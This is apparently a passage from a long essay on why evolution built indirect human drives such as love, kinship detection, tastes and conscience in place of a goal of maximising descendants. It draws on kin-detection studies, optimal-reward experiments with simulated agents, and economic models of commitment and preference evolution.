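Newly hatched chicks follow their mother, which keeps them warm and safe, but each chick must learn what its own mother looks like. A commenter under Turner's essay used this behaviour, called imprinting, to argue that genes can reach a learned concept after all. In the commenter's account, an innate circuit detects something like a large moving object that stays nearby. For a short period after hatching, such an object is almost always a parent. The circuit makes the chick attend to the object and follow it, and the chick learns the details of its appearance as it does so. Afterwards the chick follows what it has learned to recognise and ignores other large moving objects.

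The commenter calls this "proxy matching", because a crude innate detector only has to pick out the right thing until learning takes over. The detector can also pick out the wrong thing, so a chick can imprint on a person or a glider if that is the large moving object it sees in those early hours.

Turner's side accepted that imprinting happens but denied that it solves the problem he described, because the innate circuit never searches the chick's brain for the concept "mother". The commenter answered that imprinting is reliable enough when the chick's early surroundings are normal. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as reaching a concept. Both sides accept that genes can make a chick care about its own mother, and that they do so through a cue that used to accompany her.

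The commenter extended the idea to jealousy. They suggested that innate attraction circuits first pick out a particular person, and other circuits then respond to signs of interest such as smiles, laughter and touch. If so, even a motive about one person's feelings for another could develop from such cues. This is speculation, and the better evidence in humans concerns siblings.

### How people come to treat someone as a sibling

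Helping a full sibling counts towards inclusive fitness, while having children with one raises the risk of inherited disease. Treating siblings differently from other people would therefore be useful, but people cannot see who shares their genes. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed in *The architecture of human kin detection* that the brain computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an unconscious estimate of how closely that person is related to oneself.

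To find out what goes into the index, they compared people's exposure to possible cues of kinship with how much they helped a particular sibling, how much the idea of sex with that sibling disgusted them, and how wrong they thought incest between other siblings was. If a single index influences all three, the same cues should predict them all.

Two cues did. One was having seen one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn. The other was the number of years the two had lived together as children. An older child can use the maternal cue, because she is there when the baby arrives. Her younger brother was not yet born when she was a newborn, so he has to rely on time. The process would run as follows:

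1. Among human ancestors, a baby whom one's mother nursed was usually a sibling, and so was a child who grew up in the same household.
2. The brain registers these events as they happen, without any idea of genes.
3. It combines them into an index for that particular child.
4. A high index increases the willingness to help that child and, later, the aversion to sex with him or her.

Lieberman told Live Science (2007) that people who had not seen their mother raise a sibling had to live with that sibling for about 14 or 15 years before their reactions were as strong as those of people who had. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Family* reports that for people who had seen their mother raise the sibling, the time they had lived together made no difference.

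If the brain relies on cues, it should make mistakes when the cues mislead. The same article reports that people feel the aversion towards step-siblings and adopted siblings even when they know they are not related. It also mentions that a reanalysis of *sim-pua* marriages found the same pattern. In this Taiwanese custom, a family adopted a young girl and raised her to marry one of its sons. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) studied families with full, half and step-siblings, and also found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness.

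Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) noted that the effects on helping had gone years without replication, then reported six studies from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Both cues again predicted how much people helped their siblings, but having seen one's father with the newborn did not. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that an age gap of less than about three years predicted stronger aversion to sibling incest only among men who lacked the maternal cue. The results fit less well in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, where years spent with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust but years spent with an opposite-sex sibling did not, though the sample was small.

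All of this evidence is correlational, because researchers cannot assign people to siblings at random. Children who live together for longer share more memories and owe each other more favours, which could explain the extra help without a kinship index. Shared memories and favours are a weaker explanation for the sexual aversion, because they do not usually make people less attracted to each other.

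The maternal cue is also more complex than a large moving object. A girl who sees her mother nursing a baby must already know which woman is her mother. An earlier attachment, built from simpler cues such as warmth, smell and voice, seems to supply part of the signal for a later one. Genes can therefore make use of more of what a person has learned than a list of simple sights and sounds suggests, but at each stage something in the child's experience has to identify the right person.

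The same limit applies to descendants. A mother gives birth to her baby and nurses it, and a father usually lives with them, so each has cues that can attach love to this child. A sperm donor who never meets his three hundred children sees, hears and feels nothing that distinguishes him from a man with no children, so an innate circuit has nothing to reward.

### What selection has to work with

Even a drive that genes could build will spread only if selection has something to work on. Some people must have the motive more strongly than others, part of that difference must be genetic, and the people with more of it must leave more surviving children. The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, combines these requirements:

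*R* = *h*² × *S*.

*R* is the change in a trait's population average from one generation to the next. *S* is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per surviving child, minus its average in the whole population. *h*², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that children inherit in a predictable way.

Suppose a survey scores fondness for babies from 0 to 10. The average person scores 5, and the average parent, weighted by number of children, scores 5.5, so *S* is 0.5. If the heritability, *h*², is 0.2, the next generation will average 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points higher. If everyone scored zero, *S* would be zero, and the motive would stay absent however useful it would be. If people differed only because some had read a persuasive book, *h*² would be zero, and selection would again not raise the average.

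The goal "spread my genes" fails the first of these requirements for nearly all of human history. Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and the word "gene" dates from 1909. Earlier people knew that children resemble their parents, but they could not plan around shares of genes or value a niece half as much as a daughter because she shared half as many. Since nobody had the goal of spreading their genes, selection could not strengthen it.

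A value can be heritable without any gene that refers to it. A gene that made loud noise unpleasant would lead its carriers to avoid nightclubs, and a study of twins might then find that a dislike of nightclubs is partly genetic. Genes can change how much people want something they learned about in life, as long as the effect goes through something genes can affect directly, such as sensitivity to noise. This weakens the argument in *The heritability of human values*, which uses evidence that genes influence people's values to criticise "shard theory", a view Turner developed with Quintin Pope, on which simple innate rewards and learning produce most of what people want.

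### Whether people could have evolved to want many grandchildren

People can try to maximise their descendants without knowing any genetics, so the late discovery of genetics does not by itself explain why humans lack a drive to do so. People have known what grandchildren are for thousands of years. In Genesis, God blesses Abraham by promising him as many descendants as there are stars. People could think of having as many grandchildren as possible, and some surely acted on the idea. A drive to do so would also have tracked the spread of genes better than a taste for sugar or praise.

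A woman can recognise a grandchild by seeing her daughter nurse the baby, much as a girl can recognise a sibling by seeing her mother do so. A circuit that made this sight rewarding would be no harder to build than the one for siblings. Something like it may exist, since many grandparents love their grandchildren intensely. But it would make a woman love the particular babies she knows. She might be delighted with three grandchildren and find the idea of a hundred exhausting. Someone driven to maximise descendants would want the hundredth grandchild as much as the third, even if they would never meet.

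Selection could produce a wish for as many descendants as possible only if some genes strengthened the idea of a total number of descendants and little else. The differences available to selection were probably cruder. One woman longs for grandchildren because she adores babies, another because she wants respect in old age, and another because her neighbour has more. Genes that strengthen any of these feelings could make people want more grandchildren and could spread as a result, but they would be strengthening an indirect drive.

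Evolution may also have had too little time. Drives towards food, sex and care of the young are much older than the ability to think about grandchildren. Zador dates modern humans to a few hundred thousand years ago, or around 12,000 generations at 25 years each. That is plenty of time to strengthen an existing difference, since some populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults in less than 10,000 years. A new kind of connection between an abstract idea and reward may take longer to evolve, but nobody knows how long.

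Byrnes's claim that natural selection has no way to build a ruthless drive for grandchildren is a little too strong. Genes clearly could not build a drive to "spread my genes", because early humans lacked the idea and their senses gave them no substitute for it. But genes could build part of a drive to "have many grandchildren". They could make people love the grandchildren they meet, and could have made many people want more grandchildren than they do. Evolution may also have gone no further because, for people who could plan only so far ahead, loving particular people worked better than keeping count of grandchildren.

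## Why indirect drives serve limited minds better than a direct goal

Even if genes could build a drive to have as many descendants as possible, the strategy-stealing argument would work only if a person with that drive knew which acts lead to descendants and could work this out without spending time or effort. Economists and computer scientists have separately studied agents that don't fully know which acts serve their goals and must spend time and effort working it out. Both groups conclude that such an agent often gets closer to a goal by wanting other things, such as food or novelty, for their own sake.

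### What one lifetime is too short to teach

Economists describe a person's wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person wants more. In principle, an evolved utility function could count only offspring. People would then want food only as a means, as they do money. Rayo and Robson (2012) ask in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* why people want food for its own sake instead.

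One reason is that people have too few children to learn reliably which choices produce more of them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, an average of 5/3. Option B has these probabilities reversed, an average of 4/3. An individual who cares only about offspring tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A wins with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and the two tie with probability 4/9, so she commits to A with probability 4/9 + 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/3.

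A third of these experimenters therefore commit to the worse option, and the group averages about 1.56 offspring (14/9). Individuals with an innate taste for A average 1.67. If two lineages started at the same size and kept reproducing at these rates, the one with the taste would be about four times as large as the other after 20 generations. More trials would reduce the experimenters' mistakes, but couples in a stable population average only two surviving children, which allows few trials. Individuals with the taste need no trials, because the taste became common through the results of many ancestors' lives.

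Individuals still need to learn about their own surroundings. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) modelled individuals choosing between gambles with unknown odds, and found that the right utility function lets them adapt quickly to whatever the odds turn out to be. Rayo and Robson later made a similar division between what evolution supplies and what the individual works out. Fatty food has been a good source of energy throughout human evolution, so selection could produce a taste for it. But only the hunter can see where the prey is today, so he does best if he likes fat and uses his own judgement about where to hunt.

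Rayo and Robson also mention evidence that people like the smell of mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own, which matters for their children's health. Nobody is born knowing this, but in their model, a person who had all the relevant information would make the best choices with only a desire for offspring.

### A taste that corrects a misjudgement

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out how strong such a taste should be. In their model, a person has one chance to accept or refuse something, such as a piece of food. Success means living long enough to reproduce. Its probability is *p* if she eats and *q* if she refuses, and both vary from one situation to another. She has only imperfect signals of these probabilities, from which she forms an estimate *d* of the difference *p* − *q*. If she values success at 1 and the act of eating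 at *y*, she eats when

*y* + *d* > 0.

Provided that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true difference on average, the best value of *y* satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | *d* = −*y*] = 0.

This means that whenever her estimates and her taste together leave her exactly undecided, eating and refusing should on average be equally good for her reproduction. If her estimates are already right in the cases where she thinks the two equally good, the best *y* is zero and she needs only the desire for success. Otherwise, some taste or distaste for eating will improve her chances.

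In one of their examples, refusing always gives a 1/3 chance of success. Eating gives a chance anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the woman can judge it exactly. But her estimate of her chance if she refuses is a random number between 0 and 1, again with all values equally likely. Her estimates average 1/2, above the true 1/3, so she refuses food too often. If eating offers a 0.4 chance and she guesses 0.6 for refusing, she refuses and lowers her chance to 1/3.

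Now give her a taste for eating worth 1/3 of a success. Eating is worth 0.4 + 0.33 = 0.73 to her, so she eats and her chance rises to 0.4. The taste also causes mistakes. If eating offers only 0.1 and she guesses 0.3 for refusing, she now eats when she should have refused. Samuelson and Swinkels show that 1/3 is the best compromise between these errors. Their assumptions imply the following overall chances of success:

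| | No taste for eating | Taste worth 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| She misjudges refusing | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| She knows that refusing gives 1/3 | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The taste helps the woman who misjudges, but it harms the woman who knows the facts by making her eat even when the food is bad for her. The woman who knows the facts and wants only success does best, so the strategy-stealing argument holds for her. For the woman who misjudges, the taste recovers a little under half of what she loses through ignorance.

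Better beliefs could not replace the taste in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, because they assume that she uses the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate. Under any such rule, a higher signal gives a higher estimate, so without a taste she eats whenever the signal for eating is the higher of the two. Changing the rule does not change her choices. She would need to know that one signal is informative and the other worthless, and Samuelson and Swinkels assume that genes cannot supply this knowledge. A ruthless reproducer could not deliberately imitate the taste either, because he would have to know which way his judgement was wrong and by how much.

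The result depends on this assumption, because without it genes would only need to build a desire for success and sound reasoning. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that people do not use a single rule for everything, but they argue that no brain could have the right rule for every situation. They compare a taste for carrots with knowledge of vitamin A. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the effects of carrots on health. Building an understanding of those effects into a brain is far harder. People could not have discovered them by trial and error either, since nobody has enough births to learn which nutrients lead to healthy babies.

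A useful taste corrects an error people would otherwise make, so its strength need not match the importance of the act. People who like sex and can see what leads to it do not need a separate drive towards courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels use the same idea to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose each visit to a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than visiting the swamp once, but someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will probably fall ill and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning and has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 visits. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes than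 against mushrooms.

Many choices that affect how many grandchildren a person has show their effects only years later. A father who neglects his daughter may not learn how this affects her chances of having children until she is grown up. Love can lead him to care for her without knowing this.

Samuelson and Swinkels also expect what people want to depend on what is in front of them. An early hunter could judge fairly well whether today's hunt was too dangerous, but not whether there would be a famine next year. His judgement therefore deserved more weight in deciding whether to hunt than in deciding whether to eat meat he already had. This may be why a steak on the table is harder to resist than one in the freezer. In one numerical example, the best extra push towards an option is worth 3/8 of a success when the option is present and 1/8 when it is not. The same idea might help explain why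 people respond strongly to a baby in their arms and hardly at all to the hundreds they could have through a sperm bank, though Samuelson and Swinkels do not discuss this case.

### Why offspring could drop out altogether

These models do not fully explain why humans lack a desire for descendants. The woman in Samuelson and Swinkels' model has a taste for eating, but she still values reproductive success. Rayo and Robson's best utility function likewise consists of offspring plus an extra term for the person's actions. Someone with these wants would give up some expected offspring for more food. So the models show that a person who wanted only to maximise descendants could do better with some additional tastes, but not that he would do better without the original goal.

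In Robson and Robalino's model of diet, the number of offspring depends in a stable way on how much of each food a person eats. A person who wants each food in the right proportion makes the best choices without wanting offspring at all. If genes can build tastes for food but have no way to represent descendants in the brain, as argued in the previous section, tastes alone may have to guide those choices.

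Mental limits may also affect how satisfied people feel. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a tool for ranking possible actions. Collins explains in *The evolution of happiness* that the model assumes a limited capacity for happiness. The best tool in the model measures success against a benchmark that moves with a person's circumstances, so people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their peers. A parent might then be content with three children where most families have two, and feel no pull towards having as many as possible.

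### Simulated creatures that learn from the wrong reward

Computer scientists can test this idea by giving the same learner different wants and counting how well it does. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward function, from which a simulated creature learns, from a fitness function, which the experimenters use to score its whole life. For a given learner and range of environments, they defined the optimal reward function as

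*r*\* = the reward function *r* with the highest E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of a life spent learning from *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. Finding *r*\* is known as the optimal reward problem.

One of the worlds Singh and colleagues used was a grid of 36 squares, with walls dividing it into four connected rooms. Food was always in one corner and water in another, but their positions changed from one life to the next. The creature gained a point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned it no points, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and each life lasted 75,000 steps.

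Many reward functions produced higher fitness than the best of those that responded only to hunger. The best function overall gave −0.05 when the creature was hungry and thirsty, but −0.01 when it was only hungry. It therefore made thirst unpleasant in itself, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. When the penalty for thirst was too large, creatures drank often but did not eat enough.

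With unlimited experience, this type of learner would eventually find the best behaviour for any reward function. The penalty for thirst helped because the creature had only one lifetime to discover that water made eating possible. It still had to learn where the water was, because an inherited reward could not encode the location.

In a second world, the only food was inside two boxes. The creature had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, or the food would escape. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Out of about 54,000 reward functions, the best made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Creatures with this reward practised on the empty boxes and began eating efficiently as soon as food appeared. Creatures that learned only from eating could not start learning until step 10,000. Singh and colleagues compare the practice to play and curiosity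 in animals.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then looked at several kinds of limit. Their creature was a simulated bird searching for worms in a grid of nine squares, and the designers' measure was the number of worms it ate. In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square, and it could not remember where it had already looked. In another, it could not tell apart two squares inside a dark room. In a third, it failed to grasp that a fan blew it away from the worm. Their scores, converted to worms per 1,000 steps, were:

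| Limit | Moving at random | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Comparison without the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see or remember worm locations | 6.0 | less than 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Cannot tell dark squares apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Misunderstands the fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The first comparison is with a bird that remembers which squares it has searched. The other two are with the best birds that avoid the troublesome squares.

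The bird that could not see distant worms did much worse when it learned only from eating than when it moved at random. Its best reward function gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing something it had not done recently as to eating, which kept it searching. The bird in the dark room did best with a reward for avoiding places it could not predict and a smaller reward for trying new actions, which led it to take the long way round. The same combination worked well with the fan.

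These experiments have a weakness as a model of evolution, because the researchers chose which features a reward could respond to and searched the possibilities themselves. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* replaced this search with a program that breeds and mutates reward functions, and it also found some that beat the natural reward for the task. It listed short lifetimes and changing environments, both of which humans have, among the cases where such a search might help most. The learners in all these studies were simple, and the rewards concerned food, water, boxes and movement, so the studies do not show that concern for others would emerge.

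A direct goal can work well when its consequences are immediate. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, rewarded simulated agents for their own payoff plus their partner's payoff multiplied by the share of genes they had in common. The agents played a game in which each could give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. They learned to cooperate with close enough relatives, in line with Hamilton's rule, whereas agents that learned only from their own payoffs never cooperated. But the program calculated the genetic similarity for the agents and delivered the reward at once. A human with the same goal would have had to estimate relatedness and wait decades to see whether an action led to more grandchildren.

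### What planning costs

Even a person with perfect information would have to spend time and energy using it. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that human brains use an unusual amount of energy, that babies' large heads make childbirth dangerous, and that human children take a long time to mature. A brain able to calculate more would presumably have made these problems worse.

Sorg and colleagues' simplest experiment shows how planning and reward can substitute for each other. A simulated bird could see every worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and reaching and eating a worm could take eight steps. When that took more steps than the bird could plan, a bird rewarded only for eating had no basis for choosing between moves, so it wandered at random. With an added reward for actions it had not taken recently, it searched systematically.

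The added reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. A bird with no planning ability acted at random whatever its reward, while a bird that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible by valuing only worms. At those intermediate depths, the added reward sometimes helped as much as planning two or more extra steps ahead. The bird had five possible actions, so two extra steps multiply the number of sequences it could consider by 25.

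Nobody plans their life by listing every possible sequence of actions, because the number of sequences grows too quickly. Someone with ten options a day would have 10³⁰ possible plans for a single month, and a young woman's grandchildren may be forty years away. People instead judge whether a nearer result is good and stop there. A father who loves his daughter already sees her going back to sleep as a good result, so he need not work out how it affects her chances of having children thirty years later.

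### Whether a cleverer mind would need kindness

If indirect drives make up for poor information and limited planning, a mind without those limits may not need them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this idea to kindness in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains to imagine what they would feel in the other person's place, and that they came to feel some of what they imagined, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred into a more general goodwill.

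Yudkowsky and Soares regard this goodwill as a shortcut that evolved before humans were clever enough to solve the same social problems by explicit reasoning. They imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Such aliens might feel loyalty in proportion to shared genes, 50 per cent for one individual and 12.5 per cent for another, and otherwise form alliances only by explicit agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is even less likely to develop human kindness, because it does not start with a humanlike brain that it can use as a model of people. They acknowledge that their history of empathy is oversimplified.

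The value of indirect drives depends on whether a mind's limits affect the problems it actually faces. No mind can foresee all the effects of its actions, so even a very clever one might do better with some indirect drives. The experiments support this only in part. The bird that could plan eight steps ahead was a very limited mind, yet it gained nothing from a reward for novelty because eight steps were enough in its world. A cleverer mind may also face harder problems, so greater intelligence does not by itself make indirect drives useless.

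The fact that a mind is limited also doesn't show that it needs kindness in particular. Sorg and colleagues argue that the most useful reward depends on the kind of limit an agent has. Their forgetful bird benefited from seeking novelty, while the bird in the dark room benefited from avoiding places it could not predict. A mind that remembered everything about its neighbours but struggled to predict the weather might benefit from fearing clouds but not from feeling affection.

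A limited agent can also set itself nearer goals without wanting them for their own sake. People who plan for retirement save money without having an innate drive to save. Someone who wanted only to maximise descendants could likewise adopt "look after your friends" as a rule of thumb, and drop it if it stopped serving that goal. Early humans would have found such rules hard to learn, because each person saw the results of only a few lives and saw them late. Someone with records of a million lives could learn them much more easily. Written knowledge therefore reduces the advantage of innate drives. For example, Samuelson and Swinkels note that people only recently learned why some foods that pregnant women come to dislike can harm a fetus.

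Even so, a mind that no longer needs kindness may still have it. The father would still love his daughter if he could predict her entire future, and he would use the predictions to protect her. Yudkowsky and Soares' argument is stronger for a mind that develops differently from the start than for a kind human who becomes cleverer.

The inference also assumes that kindness is useful only as a substitute for calculation. If people can tell whether someone really cares about them, and treat him accordingly, a person who cares only about maximising his descendants could still end up with fewer than a kind person, however well he calculates.

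## Why caring about others paid, and why pretending to care did not replace it

Biologists have several explanations for why people who helped others left more surviving children. But these explain only helpful behaviour, and a ruthless reproducer could also help others whenever that would leave him more descendants. He would leave fewer descendants than a kind person only if the fourth condition of the strategy-stealing argument failed, so that other people could tell he did not care about them and treated him worse for it.

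### Why helping paid

The oldest explanation concerns relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene that disposes people to help a relative spreads if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper,

where the benefit and the cost are both numbers of surviving children. Suppose a woman shares her food with her sister during a hungry winter. On average this costs her 0.3 of a surviving child and gives her sister 0.8. Full sisters have a relatedness of 1/2, and 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so the gene spreads. If she gave the same food to a cousin, the left side would be 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.1, and a gene for such gifts would become rarer.

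Unrelated people can gain by helping each other if they expect to meet again, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). Suppose two neighbours exchange favours. Each favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver, and after each exchange there is a probability *w* that they will deal with each other again. If both keep helping, each gains 2 per exchange and can expect 1/(1 − *w*) exchanges. A neighbour who accepts the first favour and returns nothing gains 3, once. Helping therefore pays if

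2/(1 − *w*) > 3,

or if *w* is more than 1/3. In general, *w* has to exceed the cost of a favour divided by its benefit.

Gossip extends this to people who meet only once. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled players who help those with a reputation for helping. In the simplest case, helping benefits the helper overall if the chance that a new partner knows the helper's reputation exceeds the same ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain.

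People also choose whom to work with. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that the human sense of fairness comes from this choice. Suppose two equally good hunters together get meat worth 10. If one insists on keeping 7, the other can leave for a partner who offers 5. A hunter who offers 7 will always find a partner, but he keeps only 3 when he could have had 5. When it is easy to change partners, both greed and excessive generosity leave a hunter worse off than an equal split.

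Bullies also risked retaliation from their group. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), collected reports of hunter-gatherers who ridiculed, shunned, abandoned and occasionally killed men who tried to dominate them. Several ordinary men with spears can kill even a very strong man, especially while he sleeps. Richard Wrangham argues in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that such killings, repeated over thousands of generations, made humans less prone to violent outbursts.

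Some biologists add group selection, the disputed idea that groups with many helpers outcompeted groups with few. Within a group, someone who gives to everybody does worse than someone who only takes, so groups would have to differ a lot, and replace one another often, to offset that loss. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in 2009 that war among early hunter-gatherers was deadly enough to offset it. Sceptics doubt that the groups differed enough, because people married into neighbouring groups and took their genes with them. Part of the dispute is about how to describe the same process, since biologists can rewrite many models of group selection as versions of Hamilton's rule. The other explanations do not depend on how the dispute is resolved.

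A man who cared only about maximising his descendants could still feed his sister, return his neighbours' favours, divide the meat equally and bully nobody. He would behave differently from a kind man only in exceptional cases. For example, he would not return the last favour of a neighbour he knew was about to move away for good, and he would take food from another man's hidden store if he was sure that nobody had seen him. According to the strategy-stealing argument, he gains from these exceptions and loses nothing. That is wrong if his willingness to make them puts him at a disadvantage the rest of the time.

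### The advantage of being known to blush

Suppose a fisherman wants to sell his catch in a town two days away. He can't leave his boat, so he needs a partner to carry the fish there, sell them and bring back half the money. Nobody in the village will find out what price the fish fetched. A partner who cared only about his own gain would report a low price and keep the difference. The fisherman knows this, so he turns down the deal, and both men lose the money they could have made. The selfish partner would gladly promise to be honest, but once he reached the town he would have no reason to keep his promise.

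Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, studied situations like this one, in which people gain by committing themselves to do something that will later look unattractive. *Homo economicus* is the economists' nickname for a person who pursues only his own gain. Frank argues that such a person would want a conscience, provided others could see it. A man who blushes when he lies will sometimes embarrass himself, but if everyone knows he blushes, the fisherman will trust him with the fish.

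The same reasoning applies to anger. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), a summary of Frank's 1988 book, explains that guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain. A calculating herder will not spend a week chasing a thief to recover one goat, and thieves who know this will steal from him. They will leave a herder known for his temper alone, so he seldom has to chase anyone. According to a Cambridge University Press blog post, such "rationally irrational" behaviour is beneficial because of how it affects what other people do. If thieves could not tell the two herders apart, the second herder's temper would only harm him, because it would not deter them.

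Frank also argues in his book that guilt is useful even when nobody else sees it. People tend to overvalue immediate rewards. The gain from cheating comes at once and the damage to their reputation comes later, so even people who know that honesty is better for them in the long run may cheat. Guilt also comes at once, so it helps them act in their own interest. Guilt is another drive that makes up for poor planning, and a ruthless reproducer who planned well would not need it.

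Frank used a simple model to show what happens when people must pay to judge character. Two honest partners earn 4 each, and two cheats earn 2 each. If an honest person works with a cheat, the cheat earns 6 and the honest person earns nothing. Honest people can pay 1 to find out who is honest and then work only with each other, which leaves them with 3 each. If they don't pay and take partners at random, they earn 4 × *h* on average, where *h* is the share of honest people in the population.

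When fewer than three quarters of people are honest, 4 × *h* is less than 3, so honest people pay to check. They earn 3, while the cheats are left with one another and earn 2, so honesty spreads. When more than three quarters are honest, checking is not worth its cost, so honest people stop. Cheats then earn 2 more than honest people, and cheating spreads. The population settles at three quarters honest. If checking cost 1.6 instead of 1, it would settle at 60%. The teaching site Living Economics concludes from Frank's work that the more it costs to judge character, the more cheats there will be.

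An obvious problem for Frank is that someone with the outward signs of a conscience but no conscience would get the fisherman's business and keep the money. Frank replies that the blush and the restraint come from the same feeling and that people have little voluntary control over either, so the signs are hard to fake. The economist and game theorist Binmore (2006) doubts that people reliably show their intentions through involuntary expressions. He admits to "a weary sense of déjà vu" whenever somebody revives the debate, which he traces back to Joseph Butler's attempt in 1726 to answer Thomas Hobbes.

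Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel raise a different objection in *Emotions as strategic signals*. They read Frank as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that a rational person could adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it. Critics of Gauthier object that a rational person would still cheat once her partner had committed himself. If guilt stops her, cheating was not her best option, so there was no dilemma. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational choice, but it matters less for evolution, because nobody has to choose to have a conscience. Selection could produce a woman who would be miserable after cheating, even though cheating would leave her with more children.

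### When selection leaves only selfish people

Economists who study how preferences evolve separate what people want from what makes their type spread, using a method that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, people act on their preferences, but each type's numbers grow according to what it actually earns, and earnings stand for reproductive success. A selfish person in such a model wants only to maximise his own earnings, so he is a simplified version of a person driven to maximise descendants.

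*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) found that selfish preferences are stable in a wide range of settings if nobody can observe what anybody else wants. This is the strategy-stealing argument again, and it depends on the same condition. An earlier version also covered people who can see one another's preferences. Selfishness can then be unstable, and when people interact in large enough groups, it may lose ground from any starting point.

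*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models people who meet in random pairs and see each other's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. When preferences are visible, a way of behaving can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other way would give higher average earnings. Suppose, with Frank's payoffs, that everyone cheats and earns 2, and then a few newcomers appear who cheat the old type but cooperate with each other. They earn 2 from the old type, as everybody does, and 4 from one another, so they increase. If preferences are invisible, the newcomers can't recognise each other, and any who cooperate anyway will nearly always meet a cheat and earn nothing.

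Dekel and his colleagues also found that some inefficient behaviour that is stable when preferences are completely hidden can break down if there is even a tiny chance of seeing what the other person wants. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on how much the signal reveals. A rare signal may be enough if it reveals the other person's preferences fully, but the old behaviour can survive frequent signals if they carry almost no information. In these models people judge a partner from one signal, whereas neighbours can combine many small clues over the years.

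A preference need not be kind to benefit its holder by being visible. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game a player benefits from wanting something slightly different from her true payoff, because of how others respond. A known taste for revenge can have this effect, and so can a manager's known wish to sell as much as possible. If her contract rewards sales as well as profits, rival firms expect her to produce a lot, so they cut back their own production, which raises her firm's profits. Visibility therefore favours motives that commit people to a course of action, and it favours kind motives where others respond to kindness with something valuable, as the fisherman does.

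Selfish people can also lose ground when motives are completely hidden, if people with the same motives meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ. It is the probability that a person of the common type meets someone of that type, minus the probability that a rare newcomer does. Under random meeting σ is 0, and between siblings it is 1/2. Their "homo moralis" chooses the action *x* that maximises

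(1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

Here π(*x*, *y*) is what she earns by doing *x* when her partner does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what she would earn if her partner also did *x*. The number κ, her degree of morality, is the weight she gives to doing what would work best if everybody did it. At κ = 0 she is selfish. Alger and Weibull's main theorem is that, under certain technical conditions, the stable degree of morality is κ = σ.

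To prove this, suppose a rare newcomer does *x* while the existing population does *y*. With probability σ he meets another newcomer and earns π(*x*, *x*). Otherwise he earns π(*x*, *y*). His average earnings are therefore the expression above with κ = σ. If the existing population already acts to maximise that expression, no newcomer who behaves differently can earn more.

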